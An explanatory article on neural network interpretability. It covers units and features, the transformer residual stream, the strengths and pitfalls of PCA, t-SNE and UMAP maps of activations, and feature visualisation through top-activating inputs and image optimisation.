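# Using visualisation and experiment to understand neural network representations

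## What a representation is, and how looking at one leads to an explanation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers write the outline of the program, but a training procedure sets the numbers that determine what it computes. For each input, the network also produces long lists of intermediate numbers, and nobody has written down what those numbers mean. To find out how a network arrives at its answers, researchers draw these lists as pictures, look for patterns, propose explanations and test them with experiments.

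### Units, layers and activations

The smallest part of a network is the unit, which many papers call a neuron. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it as a short calculation. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

a = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b)

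The result, a, is the unit's activation. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A common choice for f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

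A network with only two hidden units is enough to show what such a layer does. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and its output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute functions of this kind. The reason is geometrical. If one plots the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, a single unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution with a hidden layer, which they take from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

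h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

(Their output also passes through a ReLU, which changes nothing on these four inputs.)

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden point (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The hidden layer maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to the point (1,0), and a straight line can now separate that point from the other two. Because both inputs land on the same point, no later calculation on h1 and h2 could recover which of the two input units was on. A plot of the hidden layer shows the merger, since the four inputs produce only three dots.

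### Points, directions and features

The pair (h1, h2) is the hidden layer's representation of the input, meaning the list of activations that encodes it. Because there are only two activations, they make a point in a plane, which can be drawn directly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studies an image classifier with a layer of 4,096 units, where each photograph becomes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A computer can measure distances and draw boundaries in such a space just as it can in a plane, but people cannot see it. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) argues that these spaces have no intuitive equivalent in the physical world, so anyone who draws one must first reduce it to two or three dimensions, and that reduction already involves interpretation.

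A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, and one can measure or move a representation along it. The output y = h1 − 2h2, for example, measures the representation along the direction (1, −2). Directions matter because a network does not have to give each property of the input its own unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and the small network has at least three. Unit h1 equals the number of inputs that are on, and unit h2 is 1 only when both are on. The third feature, "exactly one is on", has no unit of its own, so someone who studied the two units separately would find a counter and a detector for "both" but miss the property the network is meant to compute.

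Researchers disagree on how strictly to define "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which may be a direction or a curved shape. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. The causal requirement makes "this direction is a feature" partly a claim about what would happen if someone changed the activations, which a picture alone cannot establish. A layer may also hold more features than it has units if their directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

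### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small network with one hidden layer that works on each token separately. In writing about language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block.

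Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the blocks fit together. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every block takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. If e is the embedding, and a1 and m1 are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer 1, then the stream after three layers is

r3 = e + a1 + m1 + a2 + m2 + a3 + m3

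apart from some rescaling along the way. Since everything in the stream is a sum, a researcher can take it apart again and ask what each block contributed.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but it is still crowded. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers up to that point outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

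One could rotate the whole residual stream, and all the weights that connect to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. No individual number in the stream is therefore special, so directions are the natural thing to study there. The hidden layer of an MLP block is different because the function f acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status.

### Why known weights are not enough

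Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight in it. The weights fully explain the four-input network, since the whole table above follows from three lines of arithmetic. They explain much less about a large network. A computer can use them to work out the activations for any one input, but an explanation has to cover what holds across inputs, and there are far too many of those to go through. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs, each entered as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers.

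The designers don't necessarily know what a network has learned either, because they "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez and colleagues). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The transformer learned a method based on the Fourier transform, the mathematics of breaking signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only after training.

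Checking a network's outputs does not reveal how it computes them either. Consider a second network with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. It gives the same output as the first on all four inputs, but its hidden layer keeps (0,1) and (1,0) apart and merges (0,0) with (1,1). We have to look at their hidden activations to tell the two networks apart, which is easier in artificial networks than in brains because we can record and alter every activation.

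### Exploration and testing

One reason to look inside a network is to find something worth explaining, without a fixed idea of what it will be. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) describes a tool for this kind of exploration, which shows an image network's activations live as the user moves in front of a webcam. Yosinski and colleagues found that watching the activations change helped them build intuitions about how such networks work. If a unit responds each time a face enters the frame, for example, the user has a candidate explanation, that the unit detects faces.

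To test a candidate explanation, the researcher works out what it predicts and checks the prediction in a case where it could turn out false. The unit may respond to anything round and pale, for example, in which case a dinner plate will excite it too. Sharkey and colleagues also treat describing the parts of a network and validating the descriptions as separate steps, and the researcher has to rethink a description that fails validation.

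Zeiler and Fergus did both with an image classifier. It was a convolutional network, in which a group of units called a feature map applies the same small filter at every position in the image. To explore a feature map, they found its nine strongest activations over a large set of photographs. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels. This gave a picture of the part of the photograph that produced the response. For one map in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the pictures made from them suggested that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

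To test the method, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. When the square covered the region that appeared in the reversed picture, the feature map's activity dropped sharply. The activity might not have dropped, so the result is evidence that the method points to the right part of the image. They concluded that the test validated their other pictures too, which is a bigger step, since they illustrate it with three photographs and the strongest map in each. Surprisingly, in a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to some lettering, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. So a correct account of what excites a part of the network may still explain little about what drives the output.

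Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures to find faults in an earlier, prize-winning network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues. The first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for those in between. The second layer showed artefacts, which they attributed to the large steps in which the first-layer filters moved across the image. When they made the filters smaller and halved the step, the artefacts disappeared and classification improved. This supports the diagnosis as a whole, but because they made both changes together, it does not show how much each one mattered.

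An explanation needs to be tested on different data from the data that suggested it, because a search through many units will turn up some that fit by chance. Suppose a researcher has ten photographs, five of them of dogs, and a layer of 4,096 units that have nothing to do with dogs. There are 252 ways to pick five photographs out of ten, so each unit has one chance in 252 of responding more strongly to all five dogs than to any other photograph. About 16 units will do so by luck, and a researcher who searches the layer will find them and see what look like perfect dog detectors. Checking them against the same ten photographs proves nothing, because the researcher used those photographs to choose them. On ten new photographs, again with five dogs, each of these units has the same one chance in 252, and most likely none of the 16 will pass. Real searches usually carry a greater risk of false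 matches, since the researcher can also choose the description after seeing the pictures, trying "fur" or "lawns" if "dogs" does not fit.

New photographs of the same kind do not remove every problem. If all the dogs in both sets are standing on grass, a grass unit will pass as a dog unit twice. The test then needs dogs on carpets and lawns without dogs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, offer this as a reason for synthesising inputs from scratch instead of searching a collection of photographs, because it helps to separate what causes a unit's response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. (For the four-input network none of this arises. Four inputs are all there are.)

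### From digits to language models

Barez and colleagues trace the practice of looking inside neural networks to Geoffrey Hinton and Jeffrey Elman. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units, and in 1991 Elman tracked the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) began the line of work that leads most directly to present methods. Until then most pictures had shown only the first layer, where one can display a unit's weights directly as an image. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit deeper in the network. They worked with handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly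 the same pattern for a given unit. They also found that the pattern for one unit mostly did not excite the others.

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied this method to networks that classified ordinary photographs, and Zeiler and Fergus published their reversed pictures. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues note in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) that people often credit Zeiler and Fergus with popularising visualisation in the field, although such research began well before. By 2016 others had examined neurons in text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 many groups trained small models, called probes, to find out what linguistic information a layer contains.

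Meanwhile, researchers studying image networks turned from single units to circuits, the connected parts that carry out a task together. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models in 2021, starting with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They reported much less success with MLP blocks. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting millions of features, far too many to inspect by hand, from models with billions of weights. Textbooks are also starting to cover the subject. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) added about half a chapter on interpretability to the August release of theirs.

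The evidence in this field now comes from two-dimensional maps of layers, synthesised inputs, probes, sparse autoencoders, comparisons between networks, ablation, activation patching, and tests of these methods on networks whose workings are already known. Some researchers are also pressing for claims that an experiment could disprove.

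## Drawing a layer as a two-dimensional map

A map of a layer is a scatter plot with one dot for each input, where dots should lie close together if the layer represents their inputs similarly. Researchers usually make these maps with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. Each method keeps some properties of the data and distorts others, because two dimensions can't preserve everything in a layer with many more. For example, at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while a layer with 4,096 units has room for 4,097 such points.

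### From inputs to a scatter plot

The researcher first chooses the inputs, the layer and, in a language model, the token position. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They ran passages from old books through GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B and saved the activations at six points in every layer, including the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and the residual stream after each addition.

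The next step is to prepare the vectors. Centring subtracts the average vector, so that the map shows only how the inputs differ. Scaling every vector to length 1 keeps only its direction. These choices can greatly change the map. Ning and colleagues found that in both models the vector at the first position of a text is far longer than the rest, and a few such vectors can stretch a map so much that all the other dots crowd together.

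The researcher then projects the vectors into two dimensions and colours each dot by a label, such as the weekday its sentence mentions. Because the projection does not use the labels, if the colours separate, the separation was already in the activations, though it may come from something correlated with the label, such as sentence length.

### PCA

PCA finds the view from which the cloud of points looks most spread out. The first principal component is the direction along which the representations have the greatest variance (the average squared distance from their mean, measured along that direction). Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the activations, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue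 divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, trace PCA to 1901. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. They consider PCA plots particularly easy to interpret, because the axes are straight lines through the original space.

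However, the components that explain the most variance are not necessarily the most important to the network. For example, the hidden points of the four-input network are (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Their first component, roughly (0.87, 0.48), explains 93% of the variance and orders the points by how many inputs are on. The second component, roughly (0.48, −0.87), explains only 7%, but it lies almost exactly along (1, −2), the direction the network uses to compute its output. Keeping only the first component would therefore discard most of what the network uses.

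### t-SNE, step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It tries to preserve neighbours, and it starts by turning distances into probabilities. Let D(i,j) be the squared distance between the representations of inputs i and j. The probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−D(i,j) / 2s(i)²) / Σ exp(−D(i,k) / 2s(i)²)

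where the sum runs over every input k other than i. The width s(i) sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user does not choose the widths directly but sets one number, the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each s(i) until the probabilities around input i have that perplexity. It is 2 raised to the power of their entropy, and it works as a rough count of neighbours: an input with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm then averages the two directions, with n the number of inputs:

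P(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The dots on the map get probabilities too, from a different formula. If E(i,j) is the squared distance between two dots, then

Q(i,j) = w(i,j) / Σ w(k,l), where w(i,j) = 1 / (1 + E(i,j))

and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the t-distribution that gives the method its name, and it falls off slowly. An older version of the method used exp(−E) instead, for which w drops to 0.01 when two dots are about 2 units apart. With the t-distribution they have to be about 10 units apart. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, explains that this lets t-SNE place distant points even further apart, which prevents the crowding in the middle of the map that the older version often produced.

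Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to make Q match P as closely as possible, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(i,j) log(P(i,j) / Q(i,j))

Two dots attract each other when P is larger than Q and repel each other when Q is larger. Because the formula weights each pair by P, the penalty is large for separating two close neighbours and small for getting a long distance wrong. The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are therefore a poor guide to distances in the layer. The map also depends on the starting positions and the settings, since the dots can settle into many different arrangements that no small move would improve.

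t-SNE can also cut continuous data into pieces. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied what the method does as the number of points grows. In the simplest case, where it maps a line to a line, they proved that there is one smooth best map, but also infinitely many maps with breaks in them that are, in a relaxed sense, just as good.

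### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, also pulls neighbours together and pushes other dots apart. It links each input to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a strength P between 0 and 1. On the map it uses

Q(i,j) = 1 / (1 + a E(i,j)^b)

with a and b at about 1.58 and 0.89 by default. There is no division by a sum over all pairs, so these numbers do not add up to 1, and UMAP treats each pair separately. Its loss is a cross-entropy:

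loss = −Σ [P log Q + (1 − P) log(1 − Q)]

The log Q term pulls dots together, and the log(1 − Q) term pushes them apart. To save time, UMAP pulls together one linked pair of dots at a time and pushes one of them away from only a few other dots, chosen at random. Its main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots.

The tightness of a UMAP cluster depends partly on how the program moves the dots, which it normally does in steps that shrink to zero over the run. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, mapped the same standard collection of handwritten digits twice. With shrinking steps, neighbouring dots ended up 0.56 units apart on average. With steps of constant size, the average was 1.71 and the clusters looked fuzzy.

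### Why t-SNE ignores an added constant

Suppose we add the same number C to the squared distance between every two inputs. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(D + C) / 2s²) = exp(−C / 2s²) × exp(−D / 2s²)

The extra factor is the same for every j, so it cancels from the numerator and every term of the denominator. For any given width, the probabilities and their entropy are therefore unchanged, so the same perplexity gives the same width. This leaves P unchanged, and because the data affect the map only through P, the possible maps are unchanged.

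Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they are in the same cluster and 9 if they are in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 3, so the clusters are well separated. If we add 100 to every squared distance, they become 101 and 109, and the ratio of the distances falls from 3 to about 1.04. All the points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws the same map of two distinct clusters.

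Noise can make real data look like this. If each input is moved a distance of √(C/2) along a new dimension of its own, the squared distance between every pair grows by C, with C/2 coming from each member. Independent noise across thousands of units has nearly the same effect. This property helps t-SNE pick out faint clusters beneath heavy noise, but the viewer cannot tell from the map that they are faint.

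### False clusters, instability and hidden outliers

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property, which other researchers had examined as early as 2011, to prove several theorems. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, the score is b − a divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example above, adding 100 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered dataset has impostors with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, and that an impostor's score can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. They built such an impostor for gene-activity data from 2,638 cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart.

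They also proved that t-SNE can be extremely unstable. For any two maps it can produce from a given number of points, however different they look, there are two datasets that lead to these maps and whose squared distances agree to within 1%, or any smaller margin. The proof uses datasets whose points are all nearly the same distance from one another, which is often close to true of high-dimensional data. Adding a single point can also change the map drastically. In one experiment, t-SNE correctly showed two clusters in a set of 400 points with 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers added one point at the average of the others, it became the nearest neighbour of most of them and the clusters disappeared from the map.

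t-SNE also has the opposite problem of hiding outliers. The neighbour probabilities of every input add up to 1, so even an input extremely far from all the others has neighbours pulling its dot inwards. On any finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between one dot and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit across). In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that diameter. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the ordinary records, while t-SNE mixed them together.

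The theorems show what can happen, mostly with datasets that the researchers constructed for the purpose. Earlier theorems by others guarantee that round clusters show up on the map if they are far enough apart. The impostor datasets also preserve the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE map of a real layer is therefore decent evidence about which inputs are neighbours, but poor evidence about how distinct the groups are. Many people first use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions, which breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data with very different degrees of clustering.

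### A component that measured vector length

PCA maps can mislead in a different way. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 statements to the language model Gemma 3 4B. Some were coherent, and others were contradictions, paradoxes ("This sentence is false") or open conceptual questions. Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model's answer. In layer 12, the first principal component explained 92.2% of the variance, which makes it look as if the model had sorted the statements by one dominant property.

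That property was vector length. A statement's position along the first component correlated almost perfectly with the length of its vector (r = 0.99995). After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the component's share fell to 26.1%.

A map without clusters can also mislead. As in the four-input network, the direction that separates the groups may not be among those with the most variance. None of the four layers Lee mapped showed four clean groups for the four kinds of statement, but a probe on layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5.

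### A map of a language model during training

Even so, maps do reveal things that nobody was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues compare them to microscopes and mention maps that exposed wrong labels, duplicated samples and a cluster of retracted papers. They see maps mainly as a source of hypotheses.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP in this way to follow a small transformer through its training. The model had two layers, with 16 attention heads in total (the parallel parts of the attention blocks) and no MLP blocks. The maps were made from 260,000 tokens in context, each represented by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head, rather than by activations. A susceptibility describes how the model's error on that token varies with its overall error when the head's weights change slightly. A negative value suggests that the head helps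 to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it makes the token less likely.

The map was a long, thin shape that thickened between training steps 9,000 and 17,500. The thickening came from tokens that complete a repeated phrase, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Earlier studies of the same model had found that it develops its circuit for continuing such repeats at about this time, so the map reproduced a known result. Unexpectedly, a group of spaces and line breaks also split off from the main body and later rejoined it as a fin. Tokens further out on the fin had more spaces before them, so the model seems to have learned to keep some count of spaces.

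Wang and colleagues checked for artefacts. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared every time. They also trained three more models from different random starts, and all of them had the fin, although it did not always grow in the same way. In the susceptibilities themselves, the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% among tokens that complete a repeat, while the shape thickened. A plot of the first three components does not show the fin, even though they hold 98% of the variance, so UMAP revealed something that PCA would have missed.

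The fin therefore likely reflects a real pattern in the susceptibilities. How the heads would count is still unknown. The pattern may also depend on how the model splits text into tokens, since its tokeniser produces many single spaces.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in two-dimensional maps of activations and then tested whether the model uses them. They began with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group alone and plotted them with PCA. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a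 larger model, they found circles for days and months.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so a standard plot of the first two components would not have shown the circles clearly.

To find out whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, so a circle on the map doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

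They then intervened in the two models that could do the task, using a form of activation patching (replacing an activation in one run with a value that belongs to another input). They located the circle within the first five principal components, moved the representation from, say, Monday's place on the circle to Thursday's, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for Thursday almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer. The circle therefore contains enough information for the rest of the model to identify the starting day. They could not have established this from the map alone. The experiment does not show how the model then adds the two days.

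There is only weak evidence that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, phrases like "very late on Monday" landed slightly towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same small shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. However, explicit clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

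The intervention was more decisive. The researchers used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the representation of the day halfway along the circle towards the next or previous day. This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the days formed seven separate clusters with little in between once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

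The circular order of the days is real, but the model seems to treat them as seven separate places, and these tests don't support drawing a smooth ring through them. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange such concepts in a circle without using the circle in its computation.

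### When t-SNE and UMAP agree

If two mapping methods show the same pattern, a researcher may be more confident that it isn't an artefact. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on this argument. Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 sums of three large numbers to the model Qwen3-4B and used UMAP to map its last layer at the fifth digit of the answer. The dots formed ten groups, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within a group, they formed finer bands depending on the carry from the columns to the right. t-SNE also showed these bands, but PCA did not. Wen and colleagues call the agreement between t-SNE and UMAP "strong evidence" that the structure belongs to the model's representations.

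Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rules out a quirk that only one of them has but not an error that both would make. Islam and Fleischer note that both come from the same underlying framework, in which neighbours attract and other points repel, and that they share some weaknesses. When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP their impostor version of the cell data, it too drew much the same clusters as for the original, though in different positions. UMAP was also highly unstable on points that are nearly the same distance apart.

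Wen and colleagues also report a trustworthiness score, which measures the extent to which neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the full space. UMAP scored 0.995, t-SNE 0.991 and PCA 0.863. But this score depends only on the order of the distances, which the impostor datasets preserve. The same map would get exactly the same score whether it represented the original dataset or an impostor, so a high score does not show that the groups are well separated.

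Their other evidence is better because it doesn't depend on t-SNE or UMAP. They calculated each sum's carry before rounding down, so a value of 1.96 gives a carry of 1 but is very close to a carry of 2. For most of the series of sums they examined, distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space varied with this value in the way the map suggested. They also pushed activations along the line between two neighbouring groups, and the digit changed. In their examples, sums close to the next carry needed a push of 0.1 or 0.3 units, and sums further away needed about 0.5.

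### Checking a map

The easiest check is to draw the map many times, from different random starting positions and with a wide range of settings, and to disregard any pattern that doesn't appear consistently. It also helps to repeat the whole analysis on a network trained from another random start, to test whether the pattern is specific to one training run. For PCA, one can compare results with and without scaling the vectors to length 1, and examine components after the first two.

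Another check is to shuffle each unit's activations among the inputs, separately for every unit. Each unit keeps its range of values, but the relations between units are lost, so any clusters that still appear must come from the method or from single units. We can also shuffle only the labels, to see how often chance produces an equally good match between colours and positions. Lee did this 1,999 times for the probe on layer 18. A network with random weights is another useful comparison because it has the same architecture but has learned nothing.

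The remaining check is to measure the pattern in the full space, using distances, silhouette scores or the variance along a chosen direction. Repeated maps and shuffling cannot replace this check, because they don't measure how strong the pattern is. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 109, the clusters are real, so they would appear in repeated maps and disappear when we shuffle the data. We can tell how faint they are only from the original distances, which have a ratio of 1.04.

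## Finding what a unit responds to

A map shows how a layer arranges many inputs, but not what any single unit contributes to the arrangement. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers search a collection of real inputs for ones that activate it, or use optimisation to construct a new input that does. Both methods also work for directions, which, like units, give one number per input.

### Ranking real inputs

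Researchers run a large collection of real inputs through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones. A feature map in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in the image, so researchers often average over the positions before ranking. If the top nine photographs all show dogs, the obvious guess is that the map detects dogs.

The top of the ranking can be misleading. Suppose that, in a collection of 50,000 photographs, a unit has an activation of about 9 for 20 photographs of dogs, about 3 for 2,000 photographs of carpets, and zero for the rest. The nine highest-ranked photographs will all show dogs. But the carpets account for about 97% of the unit's total activation, and the next layer receives those activations too.

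To find the carpets, the researcher can divide the range of activations into bands, such as 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, and pick several photographs at random from each band. Picking at random from the whole collection would work less well because only 4% of the photographs activate the unit at all. A sample of 20 would probably contain no dogs and at most one or two carpets.

Another common method is to keep every image that activates the unit above a threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that very strong activations are rare, so the images that pass a high threshold tend to have activations just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and make the unit seem to respond to something else.

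Even when a unit's top images have something in common, this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer also often seem meaningful, though less often than single units do. Researchers should therefore check how often the top images for random directions have something in common too.

### Optimising an image

Feature visualisation turns the search into an optimisation problem. If a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, the aim is to find

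x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

where "arg max" means the x that gives the largest value, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), mention two advantages over searching a collection. The researcher doesn't need the network's training data, which may not be available, and has more control over what the images contain.

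The procedure usually starts from random noise. The computer runs this image through the network and works out the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, how much the objective would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the objective:

x ← x + η × gradient

η is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 of these steps. The objective generally has many peaks, and gradient ascent finds only one, so the result can depend on the starting image.

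The researcher also has to decide what to maximise, which may be one unit at one position, a whole feature map or the score of an output class. For an output class, it matters whether the researcher maximises the score (called a logit) or the probability that the network calculates from it. The probability of class i is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all classes, where z(i) is the score of class i. If there are three classes and each has a score of 2, each has a probability of 33%. Lowering two of the scores to −2 raises the probability of the third class to 96%, although its score has not changed. An optimiser could therefore raise the probability of a class mainly by removing signs of the other classes from the picture. Maximising the score gave better pictures in *Feature Visualization*, although this may simply be because the probability is harder to optimise.

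### Noise and its remedies

Without a penalty or other constraint, the optimisation produces mostly high-frequency noise, meaning fine patterns that change sharply from pixel to pixel. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, but they look meaningless to a person. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects may also appear, but the noise dominates.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose an image has 150,528 pixel values, and the activation changes in proportion to each of them, by 0.001 over the full range from black to white. Moving every value by a hundredth of the range, in whichever direction increases the activation, then adds about 1.5 to it, although the change to the image is almost invisible. Adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them, work because of the same sensitivity. The architecture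 also contributes, because many convolutional networks move their filters across the image in steps of more than one pixel, or pool neighbouring activations together, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image slightly after each step, reduces the noise but also weakens real edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. Even small transformations were very effective.

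It also helps to have the optimiser adjust waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so the method rescales them to give all frequencies equal energy. The peaks of the objective stay where they were, but the steps towards them go in different directions, which may lead to a different peak. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from faster progress and how much from reaching a different peak.

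*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), by Thomas Fel and colleagues, develops this idea into a method called MACO. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimises only the phases, so the optimiser cannot make the fine waves stronger.

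In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied optimisation over waves, combined with random transformations, to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a series of patches). For the "ladybug" class, all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to its use of attention instead of local filters. That is plausible, but the pictures can't confirm it, because the procedure may work better on some architectures than on others.

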